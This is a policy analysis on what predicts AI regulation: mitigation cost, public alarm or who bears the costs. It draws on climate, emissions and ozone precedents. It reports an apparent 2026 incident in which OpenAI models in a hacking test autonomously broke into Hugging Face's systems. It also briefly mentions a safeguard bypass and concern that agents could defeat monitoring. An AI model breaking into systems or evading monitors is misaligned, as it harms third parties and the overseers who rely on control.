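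Cost was the obstacle to pasteurising milk. Subsidised milk depots showed that people would buy pasteurised milk, and commercial investment then made it cheap. Governments eventually made pasteurisation compulsory, and typhoid outbreaks fell significantly.

Only the milk example is about a mitigation becoming cheaper. Satellites and the dynamometer made rules enforceable by letting regulators see how much a company had reduced the problem, but they did not make leaks cheaper to repair or engines more efficient. The examples better support the claim that rules follow mature mitigations than the claim that they follow cheap ones. Steinhardt also chose cases in which regulation succeeded. A proper test would include cheap, measurable remedies that lawmakers ignored.

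For AI, he is mostly concerned with the cost of oversight. METR often spends person-months on a single set of tests. Companies also hesitate to let auditors examine a model's weights, for fear of losing trade secrets. Secure enclaves might remove that conflict by letting auditors test a model on protected hardware without being able to copy it. He also observes that the EU and California already expect developers to evaluate their models, although no standard tests exist and developers largely decide how to measure their own systems. This fits poorly with the prediction that rules follow cheap mitigations, because the legal duty came before a cheap, checkable method existed.

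### Why subsidies might lead to restrictions

*Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015), by Jonas Meckling and three colleagues, argues that carbon prices often fail because they impose costs on a few well-organised energy and manufacturing firms, while the benefits go to a broad public that hardly notices them. Subsidies for clean energy instead give a large benefit to a small group of wind and solar companies and their investors, who then have a reason to lobby for restrictions on their polluting competitors. "Green industries are political allies in the development of more stringent climate policy," Meckling and his colleagues wrote, in a passage quoted by E&E News.

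Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, added that early support lowers the cost of the technology companies need to comply with later rules. In the enactment condition, new allies offset some of the organised opposition, W, and cheaper technology reduces the cost of the rule, C. Meckling and colleagues warned that with this approach, subsidised firms can collect far more public money than they need and a country can get stuck with the wrong technology.

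Eric Beinhocker and Doyne Farmer put more weight on cost. In *A New Strategy for Climate*, around the time of the 2021 Glasgow climate summit, they wrote that as clean technologies become cheaper, "the political space opens for more ambition and firmer commitments." They credited better electric vehicles with giving Britain the courage to ban sales of fossil-fuelled cars after 2030.

The best-known figure for this view comes from the 2015 paper. By 2013, 54 countries, states and other jurisdictions had adopted a carbon price. Grist reported that nearly two-thirds of them had first adopted either a renewable quota or a feed-in tariff. A renewable quota requires a minimum share of renewable electricity, and a feed-in tariff lets owners of solar panels and similar equipment sell their power to the grid.

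That order of events does not show that the first policy caused the second. Suppose 35 of the 54 jurisdictions that priced carbon adopted a quota or tariff first, and that another 100 (an invented number) never priced carbon. If 65 of those 100 also had a quota or tariff, then 35 of the 100 places with such a policy went on to price carbon, and so did 19 of the other 54 places. Both rates are 35%, so the early policy would have made no difference. If only 20 of the 100 had one, the rates would be 64% and 19%, and the theory would look much better. The two-thirds figure is the same in both cases, so it can't show which is true.

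Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, compared countries that adopted a national carbon price with countries that had none. They divided climate policy into eight types of instrument and six sectors, giving 48 combinations, and counted how many each country had used. Countries adopting a carbon price had used about 11 more combinations than countries that did not yet have one. In 12 of the 15 adopting countries, carbon pricing tended to come after every other type of policy.

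This is better evidence, but Linsenmeier and colleagues declined to call the link causal. The association weakened when they controlled for national characteristics such as income and fossil fuel reserves. A government may also subsidise clean energy to prepare for a carbon price it already plans, so the plan for a rule can come before the subsidy. The sample also left out Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Poland because the data on their other policies were incomplete. All five adopted carbon pricing early, which makes them the first places to look for exceptions.

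They also found that more recent adopters of carbon pricing had used fewer other policies beforehand. One would expect this if clean technology had become cheaper everywhere, but countries may also have copied each other. Countries that had used more policies tended to start with a higher carbon price, though this result was less robust.

Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017) wrote in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* that a causal argument would have to identify a barrier, explain how an earlier policy lowered it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. They thought this would be very hard to do rigorously. They also thought that cost might not be decisive while policy is still weak, and would matter more as governments tried to make it stricter. If so, cost should be a better predictor of how strict AI rules are than of whether they exist, much as it is for carbon prices.

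The United States is an awkward case for the theory. A carbon price passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but failed in the Senate. Congress then tried large clean-energy subsidies in 2022 and cut them back in 2025, as Driscoll (2025) recounts in *Laying Green Groundwork*. Driscoll still thinks subsidies are the right first step for a country whose growth depends so heavily on carbon-intensive consumption. That may be right, but the new industries were too weak to protect their own subsidies, let alone get their competitors penalized.

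Even when subsidies last, they may not make the later rule any milder. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, *Nature Climate Change*, around the turn of 2026) simulates the American energy system state by state up to 2050. It compares a carbon price imposed from the start with paths that begin with subsidies, and calculates the carbon price each path would eventually need to keep total emissions the same. Peng gives the main results in *What About Emissions?*.

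| Path | Carbon price needed in 2050 |
|---|---|
| Carbon price from 2025 | Baseline |
| Subsidies for ten years, then a carbon price | 11% higher |
| Subsidies for twenty years, then a carbon price | Up to 40% higher |
| Subsidies that stop and restart, then a late carbon price | 67% higher |

Peng (2026) presented a model of climate policy in the seminar *Policy Sequencing Towards Long-Term, Deep Decarbonization*. In the model, subsidies reduced emissions quickly at first but did little to shrink the fossil fuel industry, because they made clean energy cheaper without making fossil fuels more expensive. Faster innovation reduced the penalty needed later. The researchers chose the date of each policy, so the model cannot show whether subsidies make a legislature more willing to pass a carbon price. The results do suggest that a cheap remedy cannot replace a rule.

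### What companies do under competition

Companies under competitive pressure may adopt only the cheap safety measures, whatever the law says. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which works on preventing harm from misaligned AI, has made this argument in several places. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes a hypothetical company in a hurry, where only ten employees are seriously worried about misalignment. They have just enough influence to make firing them more trouble than leaving them alone, and they can use perhaps 3% of the company's computing power. Anything they introduce has to be very easy for everyone else to comply with, or colleagues will have it removed.

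Some readers thought even this was optimistic. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside*, who had experience at Google, replied that almost no useful measure leaves other people's work unaffected, and that 0.3% of the computing power was a likelier figure. Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt is similarly doubtful about burdensome measures. He argues in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* that no company is likely to secure its systems against the most capable states within four years, particularly without a crippling loss of productivity.

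All of this concerns company behaviour rather than legislation, so linking it to the cost prediction takes a further step. Cheap measures that companies adopt voluntarily become routine, and inspectors can learn from them what compliance looks like. Companies that already pay for a measure lose little if it becomes compulsory, and they may welcome a law that makes their competitors pay too. Their role would then resemble that of Meckling's wind and solar firms. Expensive measures never reach this stage because no company can afford to adopt them first.

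The step could also fail if lawmakers see no reason to require what the leading companies already do. And some cheap measures seem to interest neither companies nor lawmakers. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Shlegeris as saying that about 40 measures, none especially hard, would probably remove much of the misalignment problem, and that he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will adopt. The post also criticizes the lack of a requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA, a measure it says has long had supporters and costs relatively little.

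Shlegeris has since limited the argument in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, where he writes that developers choose the measures with the most safety per unit of cost only in some circumstances, such as when they share the concerns of the people pressing for safety. A developer responding to regulators or the public will choose whatever satisfies them. Cost still affects which demands are politically feasible, but it may matter less than whether a demand is easy to understand, whether compliance is easy to verify, and which groups happen to like it. On this view, cost is one predictor of regulation among several, and perhaps not the main one.

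### A tenfold fall in cost

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a fall in cost could achieve on its own under the enactment condition, C / R < S / W. Concern (S) stays at 3 and opposition (W) at 2, as before, so a rule is enacted only if its cost per unit of risk removed (C / R) is below 1.5. The cost of each of four rules then falls tenfold.

| Rule | C | R | C / R before | C / R after | Passes? |
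|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated content | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | Before and after |
| Verify buyers of computing power | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 | Only after |
| Test models independently before release | 50 | 5 | 10 | 1 | Only after |
| Rule out hidden aims in a frontier model | 200 | 5 | 40 | 4 | Neither |

A tenfold fall in cost makes a rule cheap enough if its ratio was between 1.5 and 15. Labels were already cheap enough, and the rule on hidden aims is still far too expensive. Engineers also can't cut every cost this way. Most of the cost of a ban on publishing model weights is the loss to users, which shrinks only if they get something nearly as good instead.

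A tenfold rise in concern, or a tenfold fall in opposition, would let the same rules pass as a tenfold fall in cost, so the inequality gives cost no special importance. People who hold this view must also assume that costs change by larger factors than concern and opposition do. There is some evidence for this. Beinhocker and Farmer report that solar power became 85% cheaper in a decade, nearly a sevenfold fall, and Anthropic's two-stage classifiers used over 40 times less computing than its stronger classifier did alone. The share of the public that worries about AI can't rise nearly as much, since if a third of people are already worried, it can at most triple. But the attention people give to AI and the intensity of their worry can rise by much more, and legislators may respond to those instead.

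### Differences between climate and AI

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a kiln or a car, so a government can compare the cost of cutting emissions from each. AI risks have no common unit, so nobody can compare a prevented deepfake with a prevented cyberattack in this way. Steinhardt accepts that the right thing to measure is less obvious for AI, and suggests candidates such as METR's estimates of how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. But lawmakers were able to require pasteurisation without a common unit for food risks, because they had a procedure that worked and that inspectors could check. The lack of a unit makes it harder to rank AI risks by cost, and probably also makes rules that demand a result (level 3) rarer than rules that demand a named measure (level 2).

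A second difference, more damaging to the argument, is that clean electricity replaces dirty electricity, while a safeguard is added to a product. Clean electricity can become cheaper than dirty electricity, and power companies then switch for their own profit. A safeguard can become almost free, but a company will usually still save a little by leaving it out. Safeguards also don't create a large rival industry. Beinhocker and Farmer counted about three clean-energy jobs for every fossil fuel job in the United States, whereas the businesses that sell identity checks or AI testing have far less weight relative to AI developers.

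Pasteurisation is again the best reply, because, like AI safeguards, it is a step added to an existing product, and it became both cheap and compulsory. Some safeguards also improve the product, for instance by catching failures that would annoy customers. Still, only half of the climate mechanism applies to AI. Cheaper safeguards can reduce the cost of a rule, but few companies would gain from the rule and lobby for it.

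AI mitigations may also become cheaper much faster than clean energy did. Beinhocker and Farmer put the fall in clean energy costs at around 10% a year, while the computing overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell from about 24% to perhaps 1% in a year. This fits the idea that cost affects which risks are regulated, but it makes forecasts go out of date quickly, because a risk that is expensive to reduce when a bill is drafted may be cheap to reduce by the time of the vote. Costs could also rise again. A commenter on the Redwood Research post worried that AI agents that are better at hacking could defeat cheap monitoring systems, and developers would then have to pay for stronger ones.

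There may be too little time for AI regulation to follow the same sequence as climate policy. Linsenmeier and colleagues found that countries took between 5 and 18 years on average to get from other climate policies to a carbon price. An article in Resources, the magazine of the research organisation Resources for the Future, draws lessons for AI from climate policy but notes that some experts expect catastrophic AI risks within several years, whereas the worst climate risks are decades away or more. If those experts are right, lawmakers shouldn't wait for mitigations to become cheap, but they still might, and the cost prediction is about what lawmakers will do.

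### Predictions for the four test cases

The view implies the following regulation levels for December 2026, given the costs and maturity of the mitigations as they stand.

| Test case | Predicted level | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content | 2: a duty to label, early and in many jurisdictions | Neglect |
| Anonymous misuse | 2 for very large purchases of computing power; 0 or 1 for ordinary access to models | Neglect of the large purchases |
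| Misaligned frontier models | 0 or 1 | Required safety results, or permission before release |
| Open weights | 0 or 1 | A ban or a licence for publishing weights |

The prediction for labels holds only if lawmakers respond to the cost per company. If they respond instead to the cost per unit of risk removed, the view makes no definite prediction, because that cost is unknown for labels. Customer verification is a less certain case because even its cost per company is disputed.

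The two neglected risks could move up the scale as mitigations improve. If the cheap methods for reducing testable misbehaviour in small models also work on frontier models, and the tests become standard, the view predicts level 2 rules for those failures, while undetected aims stay at level 0 or 1. For open weights, the first requirement would most likely be to filter dangerous material out of the training data, once someone has shown that filtering works in large models and that a regulator can check it.

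## The case that rules follow public alarm or the distribution of costs

Congress sometimes passes expensive rules and ignores cheap ones. Political scientists have two established explanations that depend much less on a mitigation's total cost. One is that governments act when something frightening makes a problem a priority. The other is that a rule's chances of passing depend on who would pay for it and who would benefit.

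### How alarm opens a window

John Kingdon, who interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington in the late 1970s, described policymaking as three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people in and around government come to see some condition as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. Major change becomes possible when all three come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Advocates of a proposal then attach it to whatever problem has just caught attention, and they must act before the window closes, which it soon does.

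Cost still matters in this account. Kingdon thought a proposal had to be technically feasible and tolerable in cost to survive discussion among specialists. A remedy that nobody knows how to build probably won't be ready when the policy window opens.

Governments often attend to a problem only after an event pushes them to, which political scientists call a focusing event. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied four types of event with very different effects: earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that outrage over the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska in 1989, ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The law that followed required double hulls on new tankers, a costly measure. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and the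 politics of nuclear power were already highly polarised.

Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of worse harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time. Birkland (2018) later argued that Kingdon's original idea was too broad. A narrow definition is useful here because otherwise almost any news story that came before a law could count as its cause.

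### The July 2026 incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The break-in had begun during an internal OpenAI test of the models' hacking abilities.

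Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. On the same day, other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on audits and transparency drawn from a broader earlier draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Both bills fit Kingdon's account well. The FRONTIER Act existed in some form before the incident, and much of the kill switch bill probably did too, since two days is very little time to write a bill.

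The incident meets most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden, OpenAI called it "unprecedented", and it suggested that more capable models could do worse. But it caused no visible damage comparable to oil on a beach, so Three Mile Island may be the better parallel.

The kill switch bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow or stop their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so in an emergency such as a loss of control. The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would have 15 days to report serious incidents. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. On the five-step scale,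 the bill is at level 2, but it would let the department impose level 4 on a particular system.

Alarm seems to explain the bill's timing, but its main requirement, a kill switch, is also roughly what the cost view would predict, because developers of hosted models can already stop running them. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards on one of them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality and suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Requiring developers to keep the ability to shut a model down should cost them little, unless regulators also demand proof that the switch would work on a system that resists it. Using the switch would cost more, since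 a system earning $500 million a year would lose about $1.4 million for each day it was off.

The bill also would not have covered the July break-in that preceded it. Its definition of an incident excludes structured testing, and it applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The break-in started during a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

At the end of November the bill was still in committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the session ended, but in September members of both parties had told the Associated Press that no AI legislation would move soon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senator Mark Warner explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." He said this about two months after the Hugging Face incident, so he evidently did not think the incident was such a moment.

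### What the polls measure

Polls give some idea of public concern, which is S in the enactment condition. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser (2026) reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that 73% were concerned, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser also compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI, and in every one more people were negative than positive. In an October poll, 64% said AI is developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

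These are large majorities, but it takes little worry to be "somewhat concerned" about something that could happen. The survival question also didn't cover what people would give up to reduce the risk, and support for an expensive rule depends on that.

Polling trends are evidence against the view that the number of worried people decides which rules pass. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It has barely changed since, and was 52% again in June 2026. Congress passed no general framework for AI in those years. Pew's latest survey came before the July incident, so it can't show whether the incident changed opinion. The headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from September, suggests that opinion has changed, but it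 doesn't identify the cause.

YouGov also found a partisan gap, with 53% of Democrats calling AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. In Pew's survey, the parties were only seven points apart (56% against 49%) in the share who felt more concerned than excited. Worry about AI is common in both parties, but intense worry may be becoming partisan. If so, future incidents could lead to deadlock, as Three Mile Island did, rather than legislation.

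### Who pays and who benefits

James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a small group or are spread across the public. Each combination produces a different kind of politics.

| | Costs spread widely | Costs on a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits spread widely** | Majoritarian: public pensions | Entrepreneurial: car safety standards |
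| **Benefits for a few** | Client: a subsidy for one crop | Interest-group: labour law, with unions against employers |

Entrepreneurial politics is the difficult category for a regulator because opposition is concentrated, which is also the reason Meckling and his colleagues gave for the failure of carbon prices. Wilson thought laws of this kind needed a skilled advocate who could rouse the public, such as Ralph Nader, whose attacks on American carmakers helped produce the safety law of 1966. His account overlaps with Kingdon's and Birkland's because public alarm is one way to overcome concentrated opposition.

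Two rules that cost society the same amount can meet very different resistance. Suppose each costs $100 million a year, but five AI companies would pay $20 million each for the first, while ten million users would pay $10 each for the second. Suppose also that a $2 million lobbying campaign reduces a rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. The campaign is worth 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million to each company in the first year alone, so any one of them would pay for all of it. It is worth only $2 to each user over the same year, so no user would fund it alone.

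The two rules have the same cost C but face different opposition W, so the enactment condition, S × R > W × C, can hold for one and not the other. Suppose concern S is 3, risk removed R is 1 and cost C is 2. If the companies' opposition is 2, the first rule fails because 3 is less than 4. If the users' opposition is 1, the second rule passes because 3 is more than 2.

The reluctance to tax home heating suggests one correction: widely spread costs are probably easy to impose only when people don't see them.

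The four test cases fit into the grid as follows. The placements are judgements, not Wilson's.

| Rule | Who pays | Who benefits | Kind of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label synthetic content | Developers a little, large platforms more | Audiences, and the performers and politicians whom fakes imitate | Entrepreneurial, with mild opposition |
| Verify customers | Cloud and hosting companies, then their customers | The public | Entrepreneurial |
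| Make frontier models safe from misalignment | A handful of developers and their investors | Almost everyone | Entrepreneurial, with very high stakes for those who pay |
| Restrict open weights | Developers who publish models, and everyone who uses them | The public, and companies that sell closed models | Partly entrepreneurial, partly interest-group |

Most of the cases fall in the same box, so the grid alone doesn't separate them well. Predicting regulation also requires knowing how much each payer would lose and whether the payers agree with each other, and AI companies don't agree.

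### Industry money on both sides

Political groups funded by the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but cannot give money to candidates.) Most of the money came from two networks with opposite aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

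The two fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts their combined spending on this primary at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million for all primaries. Stan gives slightly higher figures of over $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

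The networks then mostly avoided close races. As of late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and Sledge's sources attributed this to the industry's unpopularity. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million for a Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost.

The $79 million is therefore a poor measure of opposition to regulation, because much of it went to supporters of regulation. Spending may also have an effect even when it fails to win elections, since a legislator who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to write the next bill, and nobody can count the bills that legislators chose not to write.

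### A company that asks for rules

OpenAI then asked for regulation of its own industry, which a simple account of industry resistance would not predict. On 9 September 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, which called for mandatory national safety requirements, including common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting. He also wanted the law to make developers monitor their models for misalignment. "Policy window" in the title is Kingdon's term.

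OpenAI's position had changed considerably. In March 2025, Axios (2025) wrote that leading AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to emphasizing growth and competition with China. That August, OpenAI (2025) warned California's governor that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation. A year later it was supporting state laws as a model for Congress.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, observed that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI said it already monitored the full activity of its Astra model, so a duty to monitor would add little to its costs. Lehane endorsed four California bills, three of which deal mainly with other organisations: safety assessors, auditors and makers of synthetic DNA. One national law would also be cheaper to follow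 than fifty state laws. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* said the company's state campaign sought laws that the industry can accept.

Self-interest doesn't explain everything, though. Lehane proposed exempting start-ups and small developers, which OpenAI would hardly do if it wanted to burden weaker competitors. He also opposed using frontier safety rules to restrict open weights, although such limits would remove some of OpenAI's competition. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company quoted by Politico, was pleasantly surprised that it had endorsed mandatory outside audits in Illinois.

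The July incident cannot have started this shift either. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) was already praising state safety laws on 15 July, six days before OpenAI announced its role in the break-in. By September he was endorsing bills that the company had previously declined to support, and he gave the recent jump in capabilities as the reason. That may have been the real reason, but OpenAI may also have expected a more serious accident to lead to a worse law, and preferred to help write one now.

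### An expensive rule after a shock

An example with invented numbers shows how, under the enactment condition, alarm and a split industry could together lead to a rule that neither could produce alone. The restriction in the earlier example removes 10 units of risk and costs 40. A shock raises concern from 3 to 7, and some of the affected companies stop resisting, so opposition falls from 2 to 1.5.

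| | Concern × risk removed | Opposition × cost | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 × 10 = 30 | 2 × 40 = 80 | No |
| More concern only | 7 × 10 = 70 | 2 × 40 = 80 | No |
| Less opposition only | 3 × 10 = 30 | 1.5 × 40 = 60 | No |
| Both | 7 × 10 = 70 | 1.5 × 40 = 60 | Yes |

The cost of the rule never changed. But suppose the extra concern then halves every six months while opposition stays at 1.5. The restriction can pass only while concern is above 6, so its supporters have about two and a half months. If the restriction cost 30 instead of 40, concern would only have to stay above 4.5, and they would have about eight and a half months. Cost can therefore matter even when alarm makes a rule possible, because supporters of a cheaper rule have longer to get it through a slow legislature.

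Real politics in late 2026 looked a little like the last row of the table. Polls showed widespread worry, and in September Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said the industry should slow down. But Congress had not passed a frontier safety law by early December. The cost of the proposed rules might be the reason. However, Senator Rick Scott pointed to unfinished work on the budget and election security, and the inequality does not account for limits on Congress's time.

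### Weaknesses of both explanations

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public discovers a problem and becomes eager to solve it, then realises how much the solution would cost and gradually loses interest. If Downs was right, public alarm should fade fastest for the problems that are most expensive to solve.

A government under pressure to respond can also pass a symbolic rule that changes little. The kill switch bill could be criticized as symbolic because of its exemption for testing. Its defenders could reply that even a modest law creates an agency with powers and expertise, which a later Congress can extend. That is plausible, but it makes the theory that rules follow public alarm harder to test, since almost any law would then count as support for it.

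Kingdon's framework also does not easily explain long periods when policy stays the same. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes this problem and cites the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who argued that when a small group controls both how people define an issue and which institutions deal with it, policy doesn't change until that control breaks down.

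Wilson's grid has a different weakness in that analysts can fit it to any outcome. They can explain a labelling law's passage by saying that its costs were spread across users, or its failure by saying that they fell on a few large platforms. They can avoid this by placing each rule in the grid before looking at the result, using evidence such as published objections and campaign spending. Even then, a company's stated interests can shift considerably within a year, as OpenAI's change of position shows.

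### Where the predictions differ

The table sets the predictions of the two rival views beside those of the cost view, using the same levels as before.

| Test case | Cost | Alarm | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content | 2 | 2 or above, first for scandalous uses such as sexual deepfakes | 2 for developers, 0 or 1 for platforms |
| Anonymous misuse, very large computing purchases | 2 | 0 or 1 until an attack is traced to such a purchase | 0 or 1, because organised providers would pay |
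| Misaligned frontier models | 0 or 1 | 2 or above, soon after a frightening incident | 0 or 1, or 2 for measures the leading developers already use |
| Open weights | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 until a disaster involves a downloaded model | 0 or 1, because publishers and users would both object |

Customer verification is a better test than labels or open weights, for which all three views predict much the same outcome. If governments require verification for large purchases of computing power without a prior scandal and over the providers' objections, cost is the best explanation of the three.

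Rules on misaligned models would count against the cost view, and their content and timing could help show whether public alarm or the distribution of costs matters most. If alarm matters most, the rules should cluster in the months after July 2026 and address the kind of accident that had just happened. If the distribution of costs matters most, the rules should come when the leading developers stop objecting, and require roughly what those developers already do.

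## The case that rules come first and make mitigation cheap

The explanations so far assume that a mitigation's cost is already set when lawmakers vote. But a company has little reason to spend money making a safety measure cheaper unless someone will buy it, and a rule can create buyers. If costs usually fall this way, the prediction that risks will be regulated because they are cheap to mitigate has cause and effect backwards. Some risks would be cheap to reduce now because a government required their reduction years ago, when it was still expensive.

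This argument relies on technology-forcing rules, which demand more than existing technology can deliver. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that how a government implements such a rule greatly affects what happens to the technology. The two best-known successes are the rules on American car emissions and the rules to protect the ozone layer.

### What happened when California waited

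California's approach to car pollution in the early 1960s fit the cost prediction. The state required a pollution control on new cars only after regulators had certified two devices that met the emissions limit at a reasonable cost. It waited for two so that the first inventor would not have a monopoly. Miller and Solomon (2009), in *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations*, point out that this policy gave carmakers a reason to keep quiet about their progress on pollution controls.

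In March 1964 the large carmakers said they could not meet the limit until 1967. Three months later, regulators certified four devices from independent manufacturers, which made the limit compulsory for 1966. By August the carmakers had announced engine changes of their own that would be ready in time. They never used any of the four devices, and many of the independent firms left the business. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to suppress competition in pollution controls. The case ended in a settlement that barred the companies from exchanging unpublished technical information about those controls.

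So a policy of waiting for a mature mitigation can discourage the companies best placed to develop one. Congress drew that conclusion in 1970.

### The 1970 Clean Air Act amendments

The amendments required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from 1975 models to at least 90% below 1970 levels, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides to follow. No carmaker was yet selling cars with catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the effort, acknowledged that "people and industries will be asked to do what seems to be impossible".

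The law let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), William Ruckelshaus, suspend the 1975 standards for one year if a company had tried in good faith to meet them and shown that effective technology was not available. He turned down requests from five companies in May 1972. Four appealed, and in February 1973 a federal court told him to reconsider, because it thought wrongly refusing a delay was riskier than wrongly granting one. Ruckelshaus also had trouble finding out what was feasible. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* explains that the 1969 settlement had left an "information vacuum" about emissions research, and the agency held hearings between 1972 and 1975 to assess the technology for itself.

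His second decision, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), was a compromise. Every carmaker had told him that catalysts were not ready, but Ford and General Motors thought they could start by installing them on a limited number of cars. He therefore suspended the standards and set interim ones, which in California were strict enough to require catalysts on all new passenger cars. California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so a production failure there would do less damage.

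| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National standard, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| National interim standard, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| California interim standard, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original standard for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Almost all carmakers introduced catalysts in 1975, although Ruckelshaus had expected most models outside California not to need them. Fuel companies began selling unleaded petrol that year because lead ruins catalysts. In 1977, at the carmakers' request, Congress put off the full hydrocarbon standard until 1980 and the other two until 1981. It also relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides to 1 gram per mile, about 71% below an uncontrolled car's emissions. New cars met the amended standards in 1981, six years after the original date. Cars are now 99% cleaner than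 in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

The law succeeded late and in a weakened form, but it moved catalysts from prototypes to mass production in about five years. The earlier policy of waiting had shown no sign of doing that.

### Whether substitutes for CFCs already existed

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, when pump sprays and other cheap alternatives already existed. In 1980 industry blocked an EPA proposal to freeze the remaining uses. The 1987 Montreal Protocol then required rich countries to halve CFC production and consumption by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into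 a complete phase-out. The protocol has halted 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

The Montreal Protocol supports the cost prediction if substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were already available in 1987, but it is the best evidence against the prediction if the treaty brought those substitutes about.

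DuPont, the largest CFC producer, is central to this dispute. It began looking for alternatives in the 1970s but stopped in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely and customers would not pay more for a substitute. In September 1986 it endorsed an international limit. DuPont said in its statement that it had identified several suitable compounds by 1980, one of which it already made in large quantities, but that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to commercialise the rest. It thought that with the right incentives, companies could sell alternatives in volume in about five years, the time they would need to test for toxicity, build factories and redesign equipment. Even in March 1988, after the treaty, company officials said that alternatives for key uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge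 to Chemical Industry*.

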